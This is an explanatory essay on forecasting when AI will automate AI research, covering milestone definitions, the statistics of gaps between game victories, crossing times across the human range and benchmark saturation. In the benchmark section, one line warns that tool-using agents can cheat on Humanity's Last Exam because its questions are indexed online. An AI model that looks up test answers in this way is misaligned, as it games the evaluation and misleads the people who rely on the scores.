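# Forecasting automated AI research from game and benchmark milestones

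## What is being forecast and what counts as a milestone

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the dates of past milestones. Machines beat the best human players at checkers, then chess, then Go. Later systems passed professional examinations, and current ones finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some forecasters treat these events as points on a curve and extend it to estimate when AI systems will carry out AI research by themselves. Whether the dates can support such an estimate depends on which milestones the forecasters include and what exactly they are trying to predict.

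A milestone is a dated event, the first time an AI system reaches a stated level on a game, test or task. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reached one in May 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark yields a milestone only when someone chooses a score, such as the average of human experts, and notes when a system first reached it, so the date depends on the score chosen. Some writers use "milestone" more narrowly. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* reserves the term for specific capabilities on the path forward from the present, so Deep Blue's win would count only if skill at chess is on that path.

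### From general intelligence to AI research

For years, forecasters usually tried to predict something very broad, such as transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AGI has no settled definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and called for clearer milestones. An event is a poor target for a forecast if informed people cannot agree on whether it has already happened.

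Much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from looseness about what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in widely sold products, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In one survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour.

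Several forecasters now predict dates for milestones narrower than AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, largely drops the term in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model that predicts a series of precisely defined events in AI research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* likewise gives probabilities for "full AI R&D automation", where R&D stands for research and development.

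They chose AI research because of a feedback loop. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes a more gradual version. AI systems take over a growing share of the work of improving AI, and the improved systems can then take over more of it. Eventually AI runs the whole process, and progress compounds if no lasting bottleneck appears. A forecaster who wants to predict when a disease will be cured or a factory fully automated therefore has to predict when AI research will be automated first, because that may make later advances come sooner.

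Some workshop participants disagreed and saw AI tools as a mundane aid, comparable to the programming languages that replaced machine code. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think at least some acceleration is plausible but point out that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it. If the sceptics are right, the date of automated AI research matters much less than the forecasters suppose, though it is just as hard to estimate.

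### Assistance, coding and research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour. Writers often apply similar terms to much more limited uses of AI. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI progress as automation of AI R&D, and Chan and colleagues apply the term to anything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. By those definitions, automation began some time ago. It helps to distinguish three stages: AI makes people faster but they remain necessary, AI can replace the people who write the code, and AI can replace the people who decide what the code is for.

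Toner and colleagues distinguish coding from research by the two main jobs at AI companies, which overlap in practice. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs, collect data and keep long runs from crashing. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of its milestones, the Automated Coder, as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To model this preference, the group imagines a present-day company that removes all its human coders and gives the AI 5% of its computing power. The AI qualifies if the company's project then moves as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

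The Automated Coder test compares AI without human coders to human coders without AI, so a company that used both might still be faster than one that relied on AI alone, even after AI passes the test. The usual gloss on Automated Coder, "full automation of coding", is therefore rather stronger than the test itself. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, calls this kind of threshold parity. Adequacy is a lower threshold, where AI first makes any progress at all without human help. Supremacy is a higher one, where removing the people would raise output, as it now would in chess. Her own definition of full automation of AI R&D is somewhat above parity. It requires that if the leading company dismissed its whole technical staff, its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%.

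*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the research milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The technical definition is based on "research taste", the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Using 1% of the company's computing power, the AI must match the taste of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the company's best. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder.

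*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defined a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI that could do the best researcher's job 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. The AI Futures Project later dropped both multiples, so a forecast from early 2025 and one from 2026 may use the same name for different events.

A company could have an Automated Coder without having a Superhuman AI Researcher. Suppose it has a hundred ideas for improving its training method and enough computing power to test ten. AI agents can write, run and debug the code for any of them, so the company no longer needs human coders. But the agents are mediocre at choosing which ten to test, and they misread results that a good scientist would find suspicious. Without its scientists, the company would use its computing power on the wrong experiments. Its staff looks much as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, with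 a few elite scientists directing large teams of AI agents.

Such a company would be faster than before, but the work AI hasn't taken over would limit the speed-up. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work in almost no time, the whole speeds up by a factor of about 1/(1 − *f*). If AI takes over half the work, the company moves about twice as fast, and making coding even faster adds almost nothing. A hundredfold speed-up requires AI to take over 99% of the work.

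Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to master coding before research because tests can show whether a program works, whereas nobody can quickly verify that a piece of research has advanced the field. But they gave a 15% chance that the first AI to surpass the best human coders would already be a Superhuman AI Researcher or very close to one, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard to automate. Thomas Kwa goes further in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. His model does not separate the two skills, because he thinks early research taste is continuous with the planning that coding already requires. If Kwa is right, coding milestones are better evidence about research than the example of the hundred ideas suggests.

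### The inference from milestones to a date

Stripped of its detail, the argument from past milestones to a date for automated AI research runs as follows.

1. List dated milestones.
2. Find a pattern in their spacing.
3. Continue the pattern.
4. Name the point on it that equals automated AI research.

In an invented example, machines passed four tests in 2010, 2018, 2022 and 2024, with gaps of eight, four and two years. These dates fit two different forecasts. If the gaps keep halving, machines pass the next test in 2025, another six months later, and every further test before 2026. If the gaps stay at two years, machines pass the third test after 2024 in 2030 and the tenth in 2044.

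The list has to be fair, meaning that its entries weren't chosen in a way that creates the pattern. If the compiler of the invented list overlooked a test that machines passed in 2014, adding it changes the gaps to four, four, four and two years, and most of the acceleration disappears. Real lists have known biases. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which people propose a test as proof of intelligence and then dismiss it once a machine passes, as they dismissed chess as "just tree search". Forecasters who replace discarded tests with new ones are choosing entries with the latest machines in mind. Current benchmarks also cover mainly software engineering, as Chan and colleagues observe, and largely neglect the choice of research ideas. Forecasters also have to choose which date to use for an entry. For Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, the AI Futures Project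 notes both 7 April 2026 and an internal deployment six weeks earlier, on 24 February.

The steps between milestones also have to be comparable. A ten-year gap between two milestones is informative only if the step between them is in some sense equal to the next step, and no natural unit connects a chess title with a bar examination. Uneven capabilities make comparison harder, since a system may be far better than people at one task and worse than them at another that people find no harder. Saturation, where the best systems score so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer tells them apart, leaves forecasters without a scale for those systems. Two measures are meant to provide a common unit. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score.

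Extrapolating a trend assumes that the process behind it stays the same, and forecasters usually state this as a condition. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious supply chain disruption. Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and improvement will persist, but note that AI research has gone through stagnant "winters" before. The trend could also change because growth in computing power may slow progress, while AI that already helps with research speeds it up. The automation being forecast would therefore start to change the trend before the milestone is reached. As a rule of thumb, the AI Futures Project expects a trend to last about as long as it already has, so a short trend supports only a short-range forecast.

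Last, the forecaster has to know where on the scale the end point lies, which is hard even when the event is precisely defined. Suppose a time horizon of one month means that a company should give AI the coding tasks much shorter than a month and hire people for those much longer. Then an AI with any finite horizon still leaves some tasks to people, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. According to METR, changing one related assumption, whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, can move the group's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa avoids the problem by using a model in which AI never does all the work and forecasting the date of 99% automation instead, but that end point is also a choice. Cotra writes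 in Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the forecast. The record of games and benchmarks supplies the list of milestones and shows whether the gaps between them are regular. Trends fitted to a common unit test that regularity more strictly. Past predictions, checked against outcomes, show how well forecasters have continued patterns before. Controlled tests, which give AI and people the same research tasks or compare developers working with and without AI, bear on the end point, because a high benchmark score may not translate into useful research. Measurements inside AI companies also bear on the end point, and on whether AI is already changing the process that produced the trend. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment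 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Forecasting models turn a continued trend and a chosen end point into a date, but many of their inputs are guesses.

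## Game milestones and what their spacing can show

Games provide the oldest list of AI milestones. A game has fixed rules and a winner, so it is clear when a machine won and whom it beat. *A short history of AI schooling humans at their own games* (Wagner, 2017) quotes Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team built a champion checkers program, on the appeal of games as "a nice, simple controlled environment". Any pattern in the spacing of milestones should be easiest to see in games.

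The table lists the best-known results against strong human players. Search means working through possible moves and replies before choosing one. Self-play means a program learns by playing against itself. The dates are when the matches took place, except for Atari, six-player poker and Diplomacy, where they are publication dates.

| Game | Date | Machine and opponent | Conditions and result | Method |
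|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | July 1979 | BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, world champion | Exhibition match to 7 points, won 7–1 | Hand-built scoring of positions |
| Checkers | August 1994 | Chinook took the title from Marion Tinsley | Six draws, then Tinsley withdrew because of illness | Search, hand-tuned scoring, endgame databases |
| Chess | May 1997 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, world champion | Six games at tournament speed, won 3½–2½ | Very fast search, hand-built scoring |
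| Othello | August 1997 | Logistello beat Takeshi Murakami, world champion | Six games, won 6–0 | Search, scoring learned from millions of positions |
| Jeopardy! | January 2011 | Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, past champions | Two-game match, $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600 | Text retrieval, many specialised answer-scoring programs |
| Atari video games | February 2015 | DQN against a professional games tester | Over 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games | Trial-and-error learning from the screen and score |
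| Go | March 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 18-time world champion | Five games, won 4–1 | Neural networks trained on human games and self-play, plus search |
| Heads-up (two-player) no-limit poker | January 2017 | Libratus beat four top professionals | 120,000 hands over 20 days | Self-play, plus search adapted to hidden cards |
| StarCraft II | December 2018, announced January 2019 | AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a leading professional | Five games, won 5–0 | Imitation of human games, then self-play |
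| Dota 2 | April 2019 | OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champion team | Won 2–0, with a reduced choice of characters | Self-play with hand-designed rewards |
| Six-player poker | July 2019 | Pluribus beat professionals | 10,000 hands, one machine and five professionals at the table | Self-play, plus limited search |
| Diplomacy | November 2022 | Cicero against online players | 40 games, in the top 10% of those who played more than once | Language model for negotiating, plus planning |
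| Stratego | 2025 | Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, four-time world champion | 20 games: 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss | Self-play, plus search over guesses about hidden pieces |

### Rows that could carry another date

The backgammon row is the weakest. *Backgammon AI* presents BKG's win as the first defeat of a world champion by a machine in a recognised intellectual activity. But Hans Berliner, who wrote the program, attributed the win largely to lucky dice, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. TD-Gammon, a much stronger later program, has no such win. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a 40-game test in which it lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Robertie estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against the world's best players, while TD-Gammon was within a few hundredths of a point of them. Dating the milestone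 by playing strength instead of match wins would move it from 1979 to the 1990s.

Poker has two candidate milestone dates because it has several variants. Sturtevant records in *Artificial Intelligence*, a history of game-playing programs, that the University of Alberta's Polaris beat a team of two-player experts in 2008, though not at the most popular form of the game. Libratus won at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017.

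Researchers disagree about when a program mastered Stratego, a board wargame in which players hide the identity of their pieces, because they apply different standards. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reports that in April 2022 a program called DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online matches and took third place on the Gravon platform. DeepMind (2022), the Google laboratory that built DeepNash, announced that the game "has now been mastered". But Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that human players remained superior until their own program, Ataraxos, beat the champion Niemeijer. Third place on a server is expert play, but the table dates the other two-player board games by a match won against a champion, so 2025 is the more consistent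 choice.

Match conditions varied as much as the standards. Sturtevant points out that Watson could press the buzzer faster and more accurately than its opponents, and that Kasparov resigned one game against Deep Blue in a position he could have saved. The Stratego match was unusually fair to the human player. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, earned $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee, and knew the machine would not adapt to him.

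### The methods behind the wins

Deep Blue and Chinook both used alpha-beta search. In this method, a program works through its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, and drops any line it can prove is no better than one it has already found. A formula scores the position at the end of each line. In chess, the formula adds up features such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, with weights that experts chose and tuned. According to Sturtevant, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chinook also looked up endings in a database, which eventually covered all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces.

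Logistello, which won at Othello three months after Deep Blue's match, also used search, but its author set its scoring largely by statistics. According to *LOGISTELLO* (Buro, 2002), the program looked up patterns on the board's edges, corners and diagonals in tables whose values came from regression on about 17 million training positions.

A backgammon program cannot look far ahead because the dice create too many possible continuations. Tesauro puts the number at several hundred per turn, against 30 to 40 in chess. TD-Gammon instead learned to judge positions by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of the outcome towards its new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result. Starting from random play and a bare description of the board, it reached a strong intermediate level, but it needed features designed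 by hand to approach the level of champions.

Almost nothing in these programs was useful for *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show with clues in ordinary language. Watson drew candidate answers from a large store of text and combined the outputs of many components, each tuned to particular types of question. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016), an expert called AlphaGo "the first clear hybrid of deep learning with an algorithmic search method".

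Poker required another new approach because players can't see the whole position, as they can in chess and Go. The value of a bet depends on what the player would have done with other cards, since someone who bets only with good hands reveals when they have one. Noam Brown, one of the makers of Libratus, told Wagner that such games need "a fundamentally different kind of approach". The approach that worked for poker didn't work for Stratego, because the computation it needs grows with the amount of hidden information. Sokota and colleagues contrast the 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em with more than 10³³ possible arrangements of Stratego pieces.

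The systems for the two video games used additional training methods, which *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) summarises. AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents, some of which existed only to find its weaknesses. OpenAI Five played against its current self and a pool of earlier versions, and its designers wrote detailed rewards for intermediate achievements.

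The gap between two wins depends on when someone thought of a suitable method, when hardware could run it, and when a well-funded team took an interest in the game. Even within chess alone, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* estimates that faster computers account for 30–50% of the gains in chess programs over roughly a decade, and better software for the rest. A forecaster who extrapolates from the spacing of wins assumes that ideas, hardware and interest will together keep producing them at the same pace.

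### How long machines took to cross the human range

Another way to use games is to measure how long machines took, in each game, to cross the human range, which is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human. In 2020 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology to make forecasts, published estimates of this time for four of the games.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Time | What counted as top level |
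|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | About 1956, and before 1961 | 1994 | About 38 years, at least 33 | Six draws with the world champion |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | A rating above the highest human rating |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years | Victory over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 years | Victory over a strong professional |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) is the most careful of the studies about the top of the range. It uses Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against one another. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. The study does not count Deep Blue's 1997 win as the end point, because a player can win a short match against someone with a higher rating. Machines passed the human maximum only in 2006, when the program Rybka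 reached 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. Sturtevant also concludes, from the games themselves, that humans were still superior in 1997 and no longer competitive by 2006. Using ratings rather than the Deep Blue match therefore dates the chess milestone nine years later.

The lower end of each range is much less certain. The figure of 800 points for 1957 comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source. For checkers, AI Impacts (2020) inferred beginner level in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* partly from a 1956 television demonstration by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which reportedly raised IBM's share price by fifteen points. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could establish only that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) relied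 on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

The crossing times show no clear trend once the figures for Go and StarCraft are corrected. The two games whose ranges machines entered in the 1950s took about 40 and 50 years to cross, and the later two, Go and StarCraft, took about 30 and 20. But the figure for Go is only a minimum. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing could have taken up to 49 years, as long as in chess. The figure for StarCraft measures the time to reach a lower level than in the other games. Korzekwa notes that beating MaNa, who was about thirteenth in that year's championship standings, did not make AlphaStar the better player in general, and that the comparison depends on whether a machine may issue commands faster than a person can.

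Crossing times also depend on where the range begins. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best chess program of 1984 a rating of 1631, a little better than an average player, and puts machines ahead of the best humans by 2005. The climb from average to best took about 21 years, less than half of the 49. This matters for forecasting AI research because the relevant range runs from a new graduate student to a leading scientist, and even the student is not a beginner who has just learned the rules.

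The 38 years for checkers also include years when few researchers worked on it. Reports that Samuel's program had solved the game led researchers to think that nothing of scientific interest was left in it, and most turned to chess. Schaeffer's group started on Chinook in 1989 and had the title five years later. According to Sturtevant, the project took ten people and more than 200 computers. If someone had made that effort earlier or later, the crossing time would have been quite different, even though checkers would have been just as difficult.

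Outside games, machines can cross the range of human skill much faster. AI Impacts (2020) found that in ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what a photograph shows, machines took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Someone who thinks that AI now works like a junior researcher could estimate that it will match the best researchers in 20 to 50 years, based on the games, or in three years, based on ImageNet. The studies give no reason to prefer either estimate.

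### What the gaps support

Five of the most famous wins are checkers in 1994, chess in 1997, Go in 2016, heads-up poker in 2017 and StarCraft in 2019 (dated by DeepMind's announcement). The gaps between them are 3, 19, 1 and 2 years, with a mean of 6.25.

The simplest model of such a list is a Poisson process, in which wins arrive at random but at a constant average rate. Four gaps are too few to estimate that rate well. Under the model, twice the total time divided by the true mean gap follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom, two for each gap. The middle 95% of that distribution lies between 2.18 and 17.5. Since the total time is 25 years, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap runs from 50/17.5 to 50/2.18, or about 3 to 23 years. A forecast of the next win is even less precise, because individual gaps vary around the mean. The model's 95% interval for the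 wait after 2019 runs from two months to 38 years.

The mean gap between wins is less informative than it seems. It equals the time from the first win to the last divided by the number of gaps, so the dates in between don't affect it. If machines had won at Go in 1998, the mean would still be 6.25 years. The number of games does affect it, so a compiler can shorten the mean gap by including more games. The ten wins in the table, from 1994 to 2019, have a mean gap of 2.8 years.

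Replacing Go in the list of five with Othello (1997) and *Jeopardy!* (2011) changes the gaps to 3, 0, 14, 6 and 2 years. The first list showed a long gap followed by several wins close together. The new list ends with three gaps, each less than half as long as the one before, which looks like steady acceleration. A forecaster who assumed the gaps would keep shrinking at the same average rate would have expected AI to reach every remaining game milestone by early 2020, but it did not reach the Stratego milestone until 2025.

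Such sequences arise by chance fairly often. Three gaps can come in six possible orders, all equally likely at a constant rate, so one time in six each gap will be shorter than the last even without acceleration. A better check uses all the dates. At a constant rate, the wins between the first and the last should be spread evenly over the period, and their average date should be near its midpoint, 2006.5. The average is 2010.0 on the first list and 2005.5 on the second. Chance alone gives such an average a standard deviation of about four years, so neither list is evidence of acceleration.

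The ten-win list gives the best evidence for acceleration in the record. The average date of its intermediate wins is 2011.4, nearly two standard deviations later than a constant rate would predict, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. But this result depends heavily on three wins in 2019 that were not independent. Large companies took part in all three in the years after AlphaGo's success, when games were a fashionable target. The constant-rate model assumes that one win does not make the next more likely.

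### The trap of shrinking gaps

Extrapolating shrinking gaps has a flaw that more data would not fix. If the gaps of 8, 4 and 2 years in the earlier example keep halving, all later milestones, however many there are, arrive within two more years. In general, if the last gap was *g* years and each gap is *r* times the one before, with *r* less than 1, all future milestones arrive within *gr*/(1 − *r*) years.

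The next ten milestones then take just under two years in total, and so do the next thousand. The calculation does not depend on what the milestones are. If someone added automated AI research, a cure for ageing or a colony on Mars to the list, the rule would place each of them within the same two years.

An eight-month change in one date removes the deadline. If the third gap had been 2 years and 8 months, the three gaps would fit a different rule, in which the first is 8 years, the second 8/2, the third 8/3 and the next 8/4. These gaps also keep shrinking, but their sum has no limit, so there is no date by which all the milestones have happened. The next ten would take almost eleven years, whereas the original forecast has all the remaining milestones arriving within two. The dates for chess, poker and Stratego are uncertain by several years, which is more than the eight months that separate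 the two forecasts.

Shrinking gaps would deserve more trust if they had a known cause. One possible cause is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, but the game record contains no such loop. Chinook did not help IBM's engineers build Deep Blue, and Watson did not contribute to AlphaGo. Later teams did learn from earlier ones, as scientists in any field do. A forecaster who expects the feedback loop to cause acceleration needs evidence that it is operating, and the spacing of game wins cannot provide that.

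### Hindsight selection, unequal steps and the end of the list

Every list of machine victories is subject to hindsight selection, meaning that its entries are chosen after their outcomes are known, because a game enters the list only once a machine has won. Bridge, for example, is missing from the table. According to Sturtevant, the bridge champion Zia Mahmood offered a £1 million bet in 1990 that no program could win, and withdrew it in 1996 when a possible challenger appeared. The first expert-level program, GIB, then finished only twelfth in the 1998 world championship, and the best humans were still ahead when Sturtevant compiled the history. If the list included such games as gaps that had not yet closed, the average gap would be longer.

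Lists compiled at the time would also have differed from today's. Sturtevant quotes a claim from a 1979 magazine article that computers had become unbeatable at checkers "several years ago". A forecaster that year could have listed checkers and backgammon as finished, but checkers took another 15 years and the backgammon win was mostly luck with the dice. Both entries look wrong now only because of later evidence, which may also make some recent entries look wrong.

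Research teams also tend to pick games that seem hard enough to be impressive but easy enough to win with the methods they have. Straka and colleagues say they chose Generals.io, an online strategy game, partly because they could train an agent for it on a single graphics processor. When teams choose targets just beyond the reach of current methods, wins will come at short intervals whether the field is moving fast or slowly.

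The steps between wins are unequal, and it is hard to say by how much. The most obvious unit is the size of the game tree, roughly the number of ways in which play can unfold. Perolat and colleagues give 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit poker, 10³⁶⁰ for Go and 10⁵³⁵ for Stratego. But tree size doesn't match the order of the wins. The poker win came a year after the Go win, despite poker's much smaller tree, because hidden information made poker harder than its size suggests. Backgammon has far more continuations per turn than chess, yet TD-Gammon came within a point of a former champion before Deep Blue's match. Nobody can draw a game tree for *Jeopardy!*. Without a unit for the steps, the 19 years from chess to Go and the one year from Go to poker don't give a rate of progress, and the average time per step combines steps that aren't comparable.

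Even with equal steps, a forecaster would need to know how many are left. At 6.25 years per step from 2019, automated AI research would arrive in 2025 if it is one step beyond StarCraft and in 2050 if it is five. With five steps, the full confidence interval for the mean gap gives dates from the early 2030s to the 2130s. Game results cannot show how many steps remain, because the list ends before reaching anything like research. Sokota and colleagues describe Stratego as potentially the only classical game in which well-resourced efforts had failed to produce superhuman play. Their own program achieved superhuman play in 2025, so the next milestone will have to come from outside the classic board games.

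### What games do establish

The record is better evidence on whether progress stalls when machines reach the level of the best humans. In chess, Go and checkers, it did not. Chess programs passed the highest human rating in 2006, and by July 2020 the best was rated 3558, 676 points above the highest rating any person had achieved. If human and computer ratings are comparable, that program should score about 98% against the best human player in history. In Go, Grace reports that a version of AlphaGo revealed in October 2017 won 89 games and lost 11 against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. Checkers programs improved until they reached perfect play, when Schaeffer's team solved the game in 2007. So a forecaster has no reason to assume that AI will stay at the level of the best human researchers for long after reaching it.

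The other question is whether a method that succeeds in one domain can succeed in others. The strongest case is AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Unlike AlphaGo, which had learned from human games, AlphaZero started with only the rules. It used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, a search uses those suggestions to find better moves, and the network then trains to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. With thousands of specialised processors generating games, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours and the leading shogi program after less than two. It lost no games in a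 100-game match against Stockfish, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

Silver and colleagues used the same method for each game but trained a separate network from scratch every time. Skill at one game did not transfer to another. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Training for a new game took little time once the method existed, and after a day of training the system beat chess programs built on decades of expert work.

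More recent results extend the pattern to games with hidden information. The design behind Ataraxos also beat the leading players of a faster Stratego variant and set new records among programs in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. Its Stratego version cost a few thousand dollars to train, while earlier industrial efforts had cost millions. Straka and colleagues did without AlphaStar's league and OpenAI Five's hand-designed rewards. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their program ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Getting a machine to win at games now takes less special effort, a change that the dates of first wins do not capture.

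It is less clear how far this carries over to research. Sokota and colleagues limit their own claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". The Generals.io simulator runs more than 40 million steps a second, but the program still learned almost nothing at first, because random play hardly ever captured the enemy base and so gave it no signal to learn from. Straka and colleagues solved this by starting the two bases a few squares apart and gradually moving them to their normal distance. Parts of AI research resemble this kind of game. When the task is to make a piece of code run faster, for example, a computer can measure success in seconds. Choosing which idea deserves a month of a company's computing power is different, because each trial is slow and expensive and no fixed rule determines whether it succeeded.

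## How benchmarks saturate and what that does to dates

A machine reaches a game milestone by winning a match, but no single event marks the end of a benchmark. A benchmark saturates when its scores level off, and researchers then move on to a harder one. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Each saturation gives forecasters another dated event, and benchmarks seem to be saturating faster. But how long a benchmark lasts depends on how people built and graded it and what they counted as saturation, as well as on how quickly AI improved.

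Writers also define saturation differently. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* defines it as the point at which the best systems start to surpass human performance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. A benchmark may saturate earlier by the first definition, because models that surpass humans can still differ from one another.

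### From release to near-ceiling scores

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, dates from 2009. The usual score is the share of photographs for which a model's first guess matches the label (Our World in Data, 2024). Machines crossed the human range on it in three years, and most new models now score close to the ceiling. Two collections of language tasks saturated faster. GLUE, released in 2018, did so within a year, and SuperGLUE, which was meant to last longer, took even less time. Contextual AI adds that researchers responded with much harder tests.

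The table follows four later benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Released | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | 90.2% (GPT-4.1, 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 74.9% (August 2025) | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Early 2025 | 13.4% (o3-mini, at release) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
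| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.3% (GPT-5.4, soon after release) | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces its scores from GPT-3 through GPT-4, which reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 all the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their scores. Something similar has happened to MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, lists a 500-problem version, MATH-500, among the legacy evaluations on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

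The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a much harder set of academic questions, because language models had passed 90% on MMLU (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). The two HLE scores in the table are not strictly comparable, because the model could use tools in the later one, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Tools can make a large difference. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 63.8% with tools, whereas Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 55.5% from its own runs. Web access also makes it possible to cheat. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the questions.

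HLE has not saturated. GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% with tools, and Fable 5.2 scores 17 points more. But Artificial Analysis has already moved HLE to its legacy list and replaced it with a version called HLE-Diamond, which shows that a benchmark can be retired before anyone knows when it would have saturated.

ARC Prize's ARC-AGI series tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules. On the first set of puzzles, five models that ARC Prize lists for October and November 2026 all scored exactly 98.5%, a clear case of saturation. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, announced in March 2025, is 95.8%. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The best model scored 0.3% on an early leaderboard reposted on Elektrine. By September 2026, about six months after the benchmark's release, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%.

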